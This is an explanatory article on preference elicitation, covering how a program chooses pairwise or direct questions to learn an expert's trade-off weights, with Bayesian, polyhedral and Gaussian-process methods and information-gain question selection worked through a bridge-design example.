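# Learning a human expert's preferences from few questions: how to choose the questions and what kind to ask

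## The expert, the options and the unknown priorities

Preference elicitation means questioning people to find out how they value their options. Often the questions come from a computer program and the person answering is an expert, such as an engineer or a doctor. The program may have every fact about the options and still be unable to recommend one without the expert's priorities, which are how much of one benefit the expert would give up to get more of another.

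The expert's preferences are needed because usually no option beats the rest in every respect. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, give the example of COVID-19 policy, where governments wanted few deaths, little economic damage and little social and psychological harm, but could not have all three. Sweden chose milder measures to limit the disruption of society, while the Netherlands imposed lockdowns and a curfew, putting more emphasis on controlling infections and protecting its hospitals. Each policy can be Pareto optimal, which means that no available alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Calculation can rule out the options that are not Pareto optimal, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining options to another.

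The choice among the remaining options depends on how the expert trades off competing goals. In most cases nobody has written this trade-off down, and the expert may not be able to. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) point out that expertise is often tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into numbers. They therefore show experts two designs at a time and ask which is better.

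### Options, criteria and weights

For example, an engineer may have to judge several designs for a bridge, which are the options. Each option has a score from 0 to 10 on two criteria, safety and economy, where a higher economy score means a cheaper bridge. Design A scores 8 on safety and 2 on economy, written (8, 2), and design B scores (3, 7). A is much safer but B is much cheaper, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which is better.

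A weight is a number for how much a criterion counts in the expert's judgement. Call the engineer's weight on safety w and let economy get the rest, 1 − w. The utility of a design, its overall value to the engineer, is then a weighted sum:

utility = w × safety + (1 − w) × economy

For A this comes to 8w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 6w. For B it is 3w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 4w. The difference, A's score minus B's, is 10w − 5, which is zero when w is one half. An engineer therefore prefers A if they put more than half the weight on safety, and B if they put less than half.

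With ten criteria, as with two, an option's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. Robotics papers say "feature" where decision analysts say "criterion". *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes learning someone's preferences as estimating these weights. The weights also apply to options the expert has never seen, so a program that has the engineer's w can value a third bridge without asking more questions. The method in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) instead estimates a separate value for each option. Fifteen options make 105 possible pairs, and a sixteenth option would have no value until the expert had compared it with another.

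The weighted sum is also a strong assumption, because it lets enough of one criterion make up for any shortfall on another. A bridge that scores (0, 10), as cheap as possible and as dangerous as possible, has a utility of 6 when w is 0.4, which beats both A (4.4) and B (5.4). An engineer with moderate concern for cost would presumably reject that design at once. Quadt and colleagues similarly object that human preferences tend to be non-linear, so that an improvement at the low end of a scale need not be worth the same as an equal improvement at the high end. They use a decision tree instead, a branching set of rules that sorts options into better and worse regions. The weighted sum remains in use partly for practical reasons. When the options are too many to list, a program needs optimisation software to search them, and *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*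 notes that such software often cannot handle non-linear utilities. The weighted sum is a tolerable approximation for A and B, which both have middling scores.

### Two ways to ask

The program can estimate w by asking direct or indirect questions. A direct question asks the expert to state a priority, weight, rating or rule: "How much of your judgement rests on safety, from 0 to 1?" With an indirect question, the program has to infer the weights that would explain the expert's answer. The most common kind is the pairwise question, which asks which of two options the expert prefers: "Would you build A or B?"

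If the engineer could answer the direct question exactly and truthfully, one answer would reveal the weight. A choice between A and B shows only whether the weight is above or below one half, even if the engineer never makes a mistake. Yet most researchers in this field ask pairwise questions, because they think people answer them better. Quadt and colleagues regard numerical ratings as too demanding, especially when an expert has to keep them consistent over a large set of options. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which studies how to learn what a group of voters values, says that asking people to report their utilities outright is "typically too much to ask". Whether people do answer pairwise questions better has to be tested by studying people, since it can't be derived from the algebra.

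### The question-and-answer loop

The program starts with a belief, which is a probability for each set of weights that the expert might have. In the bridge example, w can be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each starting with a probability of one quarter. Real systems usually allow everything in between, but four values keep the arithmetic short. The program uses its belief to pick a question, then updates the belief after the engineer answers. Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The program picks the next question using the new belief, so its choice can depend on the engineer's answer. It stops when the belief is certain enough or the engineer has no more time, and recommends the design with the highest average utility under its final belief.

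The method of Calvo Pascual and Mazurek is a working example, though it tracks the values of options instead of weights. It begins with a few comparisons that link all the options together. After every answer, it re-estimates the value of each option, ranks them, and normally has the expert compare the leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. It starts at the top because only the best option matters for the decision, and comparisons among clearly inferior ones add little. When it stops, it returns the leader, the full ranking, the reason for stopping, and an upper limit on the probability that choosing the leader loses more value than the user is willing to accept.

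Some systems keep a set of possible preferences instead of probabilities. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a loop in which a modeller designs each question to shrink this set efficiently. In the simplest version, if the engineer picks A, the program removes the values 0.2 and 0.4 and keeps 0.6 and 0.8. This is quick, but classic methods of this family assume that the expert never makes a mistake. If the engineer's true weight is 0.4 but they pick A because they are tired, the program discards the true value, and no later question can bring it back. Keeping probabilities avoids this, provided that the program includes an estimate of how often an expert's answers are wrong.

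### Why close calls go wrong more often

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on that fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his theory, the impression a thing makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. A comparison involves two such impressions, each with its own error. These errors rarely reverse the order of two things that are far apart on the scale, but when the two are close together, the observer sometimes picks the one he or she would ordinarily rank lower.

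Thurstone tried this out on moral judgements. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and had them underline the more serious offence in each. Of the students, 75.4 per cent judged forgery more serious than bootlegging, while they split 56 to 44 per cent between homicide and rape. Thurstone turned such percentages into distances on a scale of seriousness, then used the scale to calculate what the percentages should have been. For seduction against forgery, the calculation gave 83 per cent and the actual figure was 82, though for some pairs the gap reached 8 or 9 points. He admitted that his theory describes one person who judges the same pair repeatedly, while his data came from many people who each judged it once. Some of the 44 per cent probably disagreed with the majority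 without wavering.

Most present-day systems use a close relative of Thurstone's formula, the Bradley-Terry rule, named after the two statisticians who presented it in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their utilities:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of A − utility of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the rule always leaves some chance that the expert chooses B by mistake. Thurstone used the bell curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic function. With suitable scaling, the two give probabilities that differ by less than one percentage point, so the choice between them makes little difference.

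Here is what the rule implies for each weight that the engineer might have:

| Weight on safety (w) | Utility of A | Utility of B | A's lead (10w − 5) | Probability that the engineer picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | +1 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 | +3 | 95% |

An engineer with a weight of 0.2 clearly favours B and picks A by mistake about once in twenty times. An engineer with a weight of 0.4 favours B by only one point and picks A by mistake more than a quarter of the time. Response noise is this chance that an answer departs from what the expert's own weights imply. Because of it, the answer "A" makes the higher weights more likely but doesn't rule out the lower ones. Since the four weights start out equally likely, the program gives the two answers equal probability before it asks.

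Under a weighted sum, only the difference between two options affects the answer. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* uses this fact to treat each question as a direction in the space of criteria. A beats B by 5 points on safety and loses by 5 on economy, so comparing a bridge at (9, 3) with one at (4, 8) would mathematically be the same question. The rule also implicitly assumes how steady the expert is. As written, a one-point lead always produces the right answer 73 per cent of the time. For a steadier expert, the modeller can multiply the lead by a constant before applying the curve. With a constant of 2, the same one-point lead produces the right answer 88 per cent of the time. The constant has to be chosen or estimated from answers, and if it is too high, the program will give too much weight to a mistaken answer.

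### Where the methods came from

Thurstone wanted to measure attitudes. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the separate idea of helping someone decide to the theories of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and Leonard Savage in 1954. Ronald Howard named decision analysis in 1966, and in 1976 Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the classic book on decisions with several objectives. A rival school uses Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives priorities from pairwise judgements and is the setting for Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's method. Many decision analysts distrust it. One critic showed that adding an exact copy of the worst of three options could change which of the other two came first. Smith and von Winterfeldt call the process fundamentally unsound, though they acknowledge that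 it is still widely used.

Marketers, by contrast, had thousands of customers and little time for each, so they used conjoint analysis, which infers what buyers care about from their reactions to whole products. In *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, Green, Krieger and Wind (2001) trace the method to a 1964 theoretical paper by Duncan Luce and John Tukey and a first marketing article in 1971. They describe a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, from the annual price to airport club admission, whose levels combine into 186,624 possible cards. The researchers chose 64 of these. Each respondent first gave direct ratings, then saw only eight of the 64 cards. In the 1980s Richard Johnson developed an adaptive version that ran on a computer. It asked respondents for direct ratings, then showed them pairs of partial descriptions that depended on their earlier answers.

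AI researchers have used the same mathematics to teach machines what people want. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarises robotics work in which a person compares two paths a robot might take. The program uses the answers to learn the weights of a reward, the quantity the robot then tries to maximise. In a driving simulator, the car drove erratically before the program had any answers, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. A common way of training language models on people's choices between two replies also uses the Bradley-Terry rule, but with a network of billions of parameters instead of a short list of weights.

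## How the system stores its uncertainty and updates it after an answer

After each answer, the program updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule. For each weight the engineer might have, it multiplies that weight's probability before the answer by the probability that an engineer with that weight would give that answer. It then divides the results by their total so that they add up to one.

If the engineer picks bridge A at (8, 2) over bridge B at (3, 7), the calculation runs as follows:

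| Weight on safety (w) | Belief before | Probability of picking A | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.183 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.238 | 0.48 |

The mean weight rises from 0.50 to 0.66. At that weight, A is worth about 6.0 and B about 4.4, so the program would recommend A if it had to stop now. It still assigns a 16 per cent probability to the weight being below one half, which would mean the engineer picked A by mistake.

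The new belief serves as the prior for the next question. Suppose the program now offers (9, 3) against (4, 8), which is the same question under a weighted sum. If the engineer picks the safer bridge again, the four probabilities become 0.00, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and the mean rises to 0.71. This step is smaller than the first because the program had already predicted that answer. If the engineer picks the cheaper bridge, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.09. The mean returns to 0.50, but the two answers still make the middle weights more likely and the extremes less likely, because people contradict themselves most often when two options are close.

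The calculation treats every answer as an independent judgement. If an engineer remembers choosing the safer bridge and repeats the choice to look consistent, the repeated answer provides less evidence than the program counts.

### Keeping a sample of possible weights

A list of four values is enough for one unknown weight. With ten criteria, nine weights are free and the tenth is whatever remains, so four values for each free weight would give up to 262,144 combinations, and a useful list would need more values per weight. Many systems therefore keep a random sample of complete sets of weights. In the simplest version, each set has a probability, which the program updates as in the table. After many answers, a few sets hold nearly all the probability, so the program has to draw a new sample from its current belief.

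The usual tool for this is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights. At each step the program proposes a move to another set of weights. It always moves if the new set fits the prior and the answers better, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new set's fit divided by the current set's. After the engineer's first answer, for example, the program would accept a proposed step from 0.8 to 0.6 77 per cent of the time, and one from 0.8 to 0.2 only 5 per cent. In the long run the walk visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) describes some common precautions: begin the walk at the previous round's estimate, discard the first steps, and then keep only widely spaced steps, because neighbouring ones are too alike.

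A sampling program takes a prior, the full list of questions and answers, and a formula for the noise in the expert's responses. It draws many possible sets of weights, and any quantity that depends on the weights can be estimated by averaging over these samples. The method's main advantage is that the samples can represent a distribution of any shape. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), for example, starts with all weights equally likely and draws new samples after every answer.

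Sampling takes time, and the expert may have to wait. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that each question requires a new run of the sampler and a search for the best question. An alternative is to keep a running summary of the belief and adjust it after each answer. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a method of this kind predicted preferences about as well as a sampling method, took much less time to update, and did not have to store past questions.

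### Cutting away a region

The polyhedral methods from marketing store the weights that are still possible as a region. For the bridges, this region starts as the line from 0 to 1, and picking A leaves the half from 0.5 to 1. With three criteria, the region starts as a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With more criteria, it is a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in three or more dimensions.

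The program takes a list of answers, each written as an inequality, and returns the remaining region, with a central point as the best estimate. The advantage, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), is that the program does not have to estimate distributions or carry out difficult Bayesian updates.

If successive cuts run nearly parallel, however, the region can become thin in one direction and stay long in another. The *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* prevents this by making its cuts at right angles to one another, in rounds of one cut per free weight. The paper, by Wei, Liu and Xu, proves that each round reduces the radius of the smallest ball around the region by at least a fixed fraction. Its formula guarantees that the largest possible error falls to a tenth of its starting limit within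 68 questions for five criteria, or 360 for ten. These worst-case guarantees hold only if the expert never makes a mistake.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, explain why one wrong answer permanently rules out the true weight. Cutting a region is the same as using Bayes' rule and assuming that all weights start out equally likely and that the expert always picks the option with the higher utility. Each answer then multiplies a weight's probability by one or zero, and once the probability is zero, later answers can't raise it.

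Suppose an engineer whose weight is 0.4 picks A by mistake, which leaves the region from 0.5 to 1. If the next three questions cut it at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the engineer answers all three correctly, the region shrinks to 0.5 to 0.5625. The estimate looks precise, but the true value lies outside the region. Toubia and colleagues note that early mistakes do the most damage. The original method, from *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), improved accuracy in simulations when errors were rare but not when they were common.

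They correct this by assuming that a fixed share of answers is wrong. If that share is 15 per cent, picking A leaves a probability of 0.075 on each of the weights 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.425 on each of 0.6 and 0.8. No weight is ruled out, so later answers can raise the probability of the true one again if this answer was wrong. This method is cruder than the Bradley-Terry rule because it treats errors as equally likely on easy and close choices. It also needs much more computation as the questions add up, because the program has to keep a region for every subset of answers that might be correct, which means up to 1,024 regions after ten questions and over a million after twenty. Toubia and colleagues tried the corrected method on more than 2,200 wine consumers and cautiously concluded that it showed promise.

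*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) replaces the polyhedron with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. The most likely weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is longest in the directions where the program is least sure. After each answer, the program combines the prior with that answer to compute a new centre and a new set of spreads. For ten weights, it stores 65 numbers, however many questions the expert has answered.

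An exact update requires integrating over all the weights at once, which is slow. Sauré and Vielma show that their approximation needs only a one-dimensional integral, however many criteria there are. This works because an answer depends on the weights only through the difference in utility between the two options. The program updates the probability distribution of that difference, then adjusts the rest of the distribution over the weights to match. In their simulations, the method beat the other geometric methods, and the respondent noticed no delay between questions.

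A Gaussian can misrepresent a belief because it is symmetrical and actual beliefs often aren't. After the engineer's first answer, a Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the four-value belief would put 1.5 per cent of its probability on weights above 1, which are impossible. That is harmless here, but the mismatch in shape can matter when the belief is strongly lopsided.

### When no set of weights fits

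Samples, regions and ellipsoids all assume that some set of weights describes the expert. Suppose the engineer refuses any bridge that scores below 4 on safety, and otherwise gives safety a weight of 0.4. Offered A at (8, 2) or B at (3, 7), the engineer picks A, because B is too dangerous. Offered (9, 3) or (4, 8), the engineer picks (4, 8), because both bridges are safe enough and the second is much cheaper. Neither answer is a mistake, but a weighted sum treats the two questions as identical, because the scores differ by the same amounts in both.

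The first answer requires a weight above one half and the second requires one below it, so the region method now has no possible weights left. This at least makes the problem obvious. A program that keeps probabilities instead treats the conflict as response noise. It assigns the four weights probabilities of 0.09, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.09, which give a mean weight of 0.50. At that weight, the reckless bridge at (0, 10) has a utility of 5, the same as A. More questions of the same sort would only raise the probability that the weight is 0.4 or 0.6, and would never reveal the safety limit.

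A milder version of the problem arises when the program approximates a curved utility with straight segments. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) calls an answer that conflicts with the approximation a "direction error". Such an answer may lead the program to cut away the wrong side even though the expert answered correctly. Wei, Liu and Xu avoid this by asking only about outcomes at the points where the segments join, because the approximation matches the real curve there.

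The modeller can also improve the weighted sum by adding criteria. A criterion worth one if a design scores at least 4 on safety, and zero otherwise, would capture the engineer's limit if the modeller knew where that limit was. Criteria may also interact, as when cheap maintenance matters much more on a bridge that needs a lot of it. The modeller can represent this by adding the product of the two scores as a new criterion. But ten criteria make 45 pairs, and the expert would have to answer enough questions to estimate 45 more weights.

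### Learning the utility of every option

A Gaussian process drops the weights and stores a belief about utility itself. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) adopts it for robots because weighted sums of hand-picked criteria are too limited to express many preferences. The process gives each option a mean utility and a margin of uncertainty. It links the options through a kernel, a formula that makes similar options have similar utilities. A common choice is:

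kernel = s² × e^(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

Here s sets how widely utilities vary, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two options' utilities falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for options one length-scale apart and about 0.01 for options three length-scales apart. If the engineer likes the bridge at (8, 2), the program therefore raises its estimate for (7, 3) and hardly changes its estimate for (2, 9). The program uses the comparisons, a kernel and a noise level to compute a curve that can bend, peak or reflect interactions between criteria.

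*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) points out that the belief is not Gaussian after comparisons, so the program must either sample from it or approximate it. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable set of utilities, balancing agreement with the answers against smoothness, then fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at that peak. *DT-PBO* (2025), whose own preference model is a decision tree, uses the Laplace approximation because it is computationally simple. In a standard Gaussian process, computation grows with the cube of the number of options compared, which is trivial for dozens and heavy for thousands. When there are very many preferences, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) suggests training on a subset or using a faster approximation.

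The Laplace approximation can be poor when answers are few. Learning that A beats B sets a lower limit on A's utility relative to B's but no upper limit, so the exact belief has a longer tail on one side. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares the exact belief with the Laplace approximation after seven random comparisons. At one of the points examined, the approximation heavily underestimated both the mean utility and the range of plausible utilities. This matters in practice because a busy expert may not give many more than seven answers.

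Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, tested a Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation on thirteen people, who compared game-controller vibrations that differed in four settings, such as strength and rhythm. After each of 40 comparisons, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the program used the rating to set the response noise. If one vibration's utility is one point higher than the other's, the modelled chance that the person picks it is 54 per cent when they are very unsure and close to 100 per cent when they are very sure, ignoring a small allowance for other noise. This makes sensible use of what people know about their own doubts, but a confident mistake does almost as much harm as it would in the region method.

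The model then predicted 92.3 per cent of the participants' choices in four further comparisons each. Three of the four were easy tests, because they set the vibration the model rated highest against one it rated clearly lower, and one of those three was a repeat with the sides swapped. When participants tuned their own ideal vibration by hand, the model ranked it on average above 81 per cent of the possible settings and below the rest.

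A Gaussian process of this kind would still inaccurately model the preferences of the engineer with a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues assume that preferences change smoothly, but this engineer accepts a bridge that scores 4.1 on safety and refuses one that scores 3.9. Unless the program asked many questions about bridges with scores close to the limit, it would model the limit as a gradual change.

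If the modeller knows the general shape of the preference, a formula with that shape may be a better choice. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) uses such a formula for hearing-aid settings. It assumes that the user has a favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it. A weighted sum cannot represent this preference because it always rates the highest or lowest value of a setting as best. The formula has two unknowns per setting, the favourite value and how much the user minds departing from it. The paper cites earlier work in which a formula of this type outperformed Gaussian processes. The formula would fail for a user with two separate favourites.

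### Starting from a good prior

A good prior reduces the number of questions the program needs to ask. If the records of past projects led the program to begin with probabilities of 0.02, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.48, it would start exactly one answer ahead. A misleading prior increases the number of questions. Suppose the engineer's weight is really 0.2. A program that began with those probabilities would give that value only 18 per cent after the engineer picked B twice, whereas one that began with equal probabilities would give it 48 per cent after a single B.

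Priors can come from other people's answers or from what experts say they know. In robotics they often come from demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot how to do a task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem that demonstrations are good evidence about some criteria and bad evidence about others. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to the person nearby. A program that treats the demonstration as equally good evidence about every criterion infers that this distance matters little, and then uses its first questions to correct the error.

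Their method begins with a diagnosis that sorts the criteria into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It finds the neglected ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and asks a language model ten times whether each criterion matters to the task. It then summarises the belief from the demonstrations as a Gaussian and edits it in three blocks:

- For well-taught criteria it keeps the mean and spread that came from the demonstrations.
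- For neglected criteria it discards the evidence and makes every weight equally likely, so that only the person's answers can determine it.
- For irrelevant criteria it holds the weight near zero, more tightly the more often the language model voted that the criterion did not matter.

The program's uncertainty is now almost entirely about the neglected criteria, so a rule that selects informative questions picks pairs that differ on them. The program can also display an explanation that identifies the uncertain criterion, with a request to concentrate on it. When it does, it counts the answer as evidence about that criterion alone.

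Merker and colleagues first tested the prior on simulated people in two scenes. In one, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove, and in the other it carried a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant criteria and four distracting objects. The researchers tested 20 combinations in which one or two relevant criteria were left out of the demonstrations, and scored each method by the true quality of the 20 movements it ranked highest. On average, the edited prior beat standard active learning by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a combination with two criteria left out.

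The gain came from editing the Gaussian. The unedited Gaussian did worse than the standard method, which samples the belief directly, so the summary alone lost useful information. A version that suppressed only the irrelevant criteria did better than the standard method but worse than the full method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected criteria. But when the diagnosis wrongly marked a well-taught criterion as neglected, the program discarded good evidence, and it did worse than a version with the correct diagnosis until the person's answers made up for the loss.

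Twelve people then tried the coffee task under four conditions, which paired the old or new prior with explanations or no explanations. In each condition, they did two tasks and answered ten questions in each. The new prior and the explanations each improved what the robot learned by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also reduced participants' reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the prior did not affect it. Even so, participants did not clearly prefer having explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the named criterion over the others, and another liked balancing the criteria personally.

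The simulations support that complaint. In those with one neglected criterion, explanations helped at first, but results later declined because answers about a single criterion give no information on how to balance it against the rest. The simulated people attended to everything even without an explanation, so explanations could only narrow the evidence from their answers. Real people may benefit more from explanations that direct their attention, which would explain why the explanations still helped after ten questions in the human study.

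That study also tested the prior under favourable conditions. A program supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants. The researchers told every participant the task's four goals in advance and always gave the robot a correct diagnosis of what it had missed. The results therefore show how well the prior works when the diagnosis is correct, and only the simulations measure the harm from a wrong one.

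## Choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty

Before the program asks a question, it can use its belief to predict how likely each answer is and how each would change that belief. Active selection means choosing every question by a score computed from these predictions, not at random or from a fixed list. The most common score is information gain, the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty about the weights.

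### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of how uncertain a belief is comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. He called it entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely weights have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions would identify the right one if the answers were never wrong. A belief that puts all its probability on one weight has an entropy of zero.

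After the engineer picks bridge A at (8, 2) over bridge B at (3, 7), the program's probabilities for the four weights are 0.02, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.48. Their entropy is 1.56 bits, which is 0.44 bits less than before the answer. Picking B would have reduced the entropy by the same amount, because the four weights lie symmetrically around one half. The question's information gain is therefore 0.44 bits.

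Computing it this way is slow. A program with 1,000 candidate questions would have to work out 2,000 hypothetical beliefs, one for each answer to each question, and find the entropy of every one. With ten criteria, even a single one of those entropies is hard to estimate. Fortunately there is a shortcut, which comes from counting the uncertainty about the weights and the answer together. Someone could learn the weights first and the answer afterwards, or the answer first and then the weights, and the total must be the same:

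H(weights) + H(answer, given the weights) = H(answer) + H(weights, given the answer)

Here H stands for entropy, averaged over whatever is given. Moving one term across each way leaves the information gain on the left:

H(weights) − H(weights, given the answer) = H(answer) − H(answer, given the weights)

The information gain equals the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the weights were known. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) describes this as a symmetry in which the answer gives as much information about the weights as the weights would give about the answer. Uncertainty about the answer is much easier to compute than uncertainty about the weights, because a pairwise question has only two answers. The program finds the probability of each answer under every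 set of weights in its sample, then averages over the sample.

### Why an unpredictable answer may teach nothing

For A against B, the program assigns each answer a probability of one half, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Given a weight of either 0.2 or 0.8, it could predict the answer 95 per cent of the time, leaving 0.28 bits of uncertainty. Given a weight of either 0.4 or 0.6, it could do so only 73 per cent of the time, leaving 0.84 bits. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.56 bits, and subtracting this from 1 bit gives 0.44 bits, as before.

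Suppose the program offers two nearly identical bridges, (5.2, 4.8) and (4.8, 5.2). The safer one leads by only 0.8w − 0.4 points, so the four possible engineers would pick it 44, 48, 52 and 56 per cent of the time. Both answers are again equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is again 1 bit. But knowing the weight would reduce that uncertainty only to 0.994 bits, so the program would learn about 0.006 bits from the answer. It would need more than 70 such questions to learn as much as it does from A against B.

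A third question compares (8, 8) with (3, 3). The first bridge scores 5 points higher whatever the weight is, so every engineer picks it 99.3 per cent of the time. The small uncertainty about the answer comes entirely from response noise, so the information gain is exactly zero.

An answer can be hard to predict because the program doesn't know the expert's weights or because the expert is nearly indifferent between the options. Asking the question helps only with the first problem. A good question is one that experts with different possible weights would answer differently, with each fairly sure of their answer.

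Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the program can get firmer answers by comparing designs that differ more. An engineer's choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives 0.72 bits, well above the 0.44 for A against B. This is worrying because selecting questions this way favors extreme designs, where a weighted sum is least believable. An engineer with a safety limit, for example, would refuse the bridge at (0, 10).

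### Rules that compete with information gain

Several older rules are simpler to compute. The table shows how they score the three bridge questions under the starting belief.

| Question | Split of the possible weights | Probability removed, whichever answer comes | Fisher information at w = 0.5 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) or (3, 7) | 50–50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.44 bits |
| (5.2, 4.8) or (4.8, 5.2) | 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.006 bits |
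| (8, 8) or (3, 3) | 100–0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 bits |

Halving is the natural rule for the polyhedral methods. Each question divides the region of possible weights in two. The program adds up the probability on each side and picks the question with the most even split. If the expert never makes a mistake, this is the same as maximising information gain, and an even split yields one bit.

Pallone and colleagues prove that halving stays optimal for an expert who makes mistakes, as long as the error rate is the same for easy and close choices. With an error rate of 15 per cent, every even split gives 0.39 bits of information, whatever the earlier answers were. The program doesn't need to find a perfect split, because the loss grows only with the square of the distance from it. A 40–60 split still gives 0.38 bits. But if people err more on close choices, as Thurstone found, the proof's assumption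 fails. Halving then gives no reason to prefer A against B over the pair of near-identical bridges, because the dividing line is at one half for both.

Volume removal tries to allow for noisy answers. In a Bayes' rule update, the program multiplies the probability of each possible set of preferences by the probability of the answer given those preferences. Before rescaling, the products add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The program picks the question whose less helpful answer would remove the most volume. Robotics researchers adopted this rule for teaching robots, but Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that it gives the highest possible score to an absurd question, one that offers two copies of the same option. Each answer then has a probability of one half, so either answer removes half the volume.

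Volume removal scores the first two questions in the table equally, but it does worse after the engineer has picked A once. The program could now ask about (6, 2) and (3, 9), whose dividing line is at 0.7, in the middle of the remaining probability. That question removes at least 0.45 of the volume and is worth 0.25 bits of information. The near-identical pair removes at least 0.47 but is worth only 0.003 bits. Volume removal therefore picks the near-identical pair, and the program learns almost nothing from the engineer's answer.

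Optimal design comes from statistics and uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes as the weight changes. For a pairwise question under the Bradley-Terry rule it is:

Fisher information = (change in the lead per unit of weight)² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the probability of picking the first option. For A against B, the lead is 10w − 5, so it changes by 10 for each unit of weight. At w = 0.5, the Fisher information is therefore 100 × 0.25, or 25. For the near-identical bridges, the lead changes by only 0.8, so the Fisher information is 0.16. Fisher information adds up over independent answers, and the typical error of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen answers worth 25 each would give an error of about 0.05.

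With several weights, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the designer has to reduce it to one number. D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights. When the belief is Gaussian, a smaller ellipsoid means lower entropy, so D-optimal design and information gain tend to select the same questions once there are many answers.

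Fisher information and information gain can disagree early on, because Fisher information depends on the weight that the program is trying to find. A against B scores 25 if the true weight is 0.5 but only 4.5 if it is 0.8. A program that plugs in its best guess may therefore choose questions suited to an expert with a different weight. It can instead average the score over its belief about the weight, but this takes more computation and removes much of Fisher information's advantage over information gain.

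### Searching a list or making up a question

Whichever score it uses, the program has to find the question that maximises it. The standard method is to score every pair in a pool of options. Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, and for each pair the program must average over its whole sample of weights while the expert waits. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) avoid this search by computing the best pair directly, which they call query synthesis.

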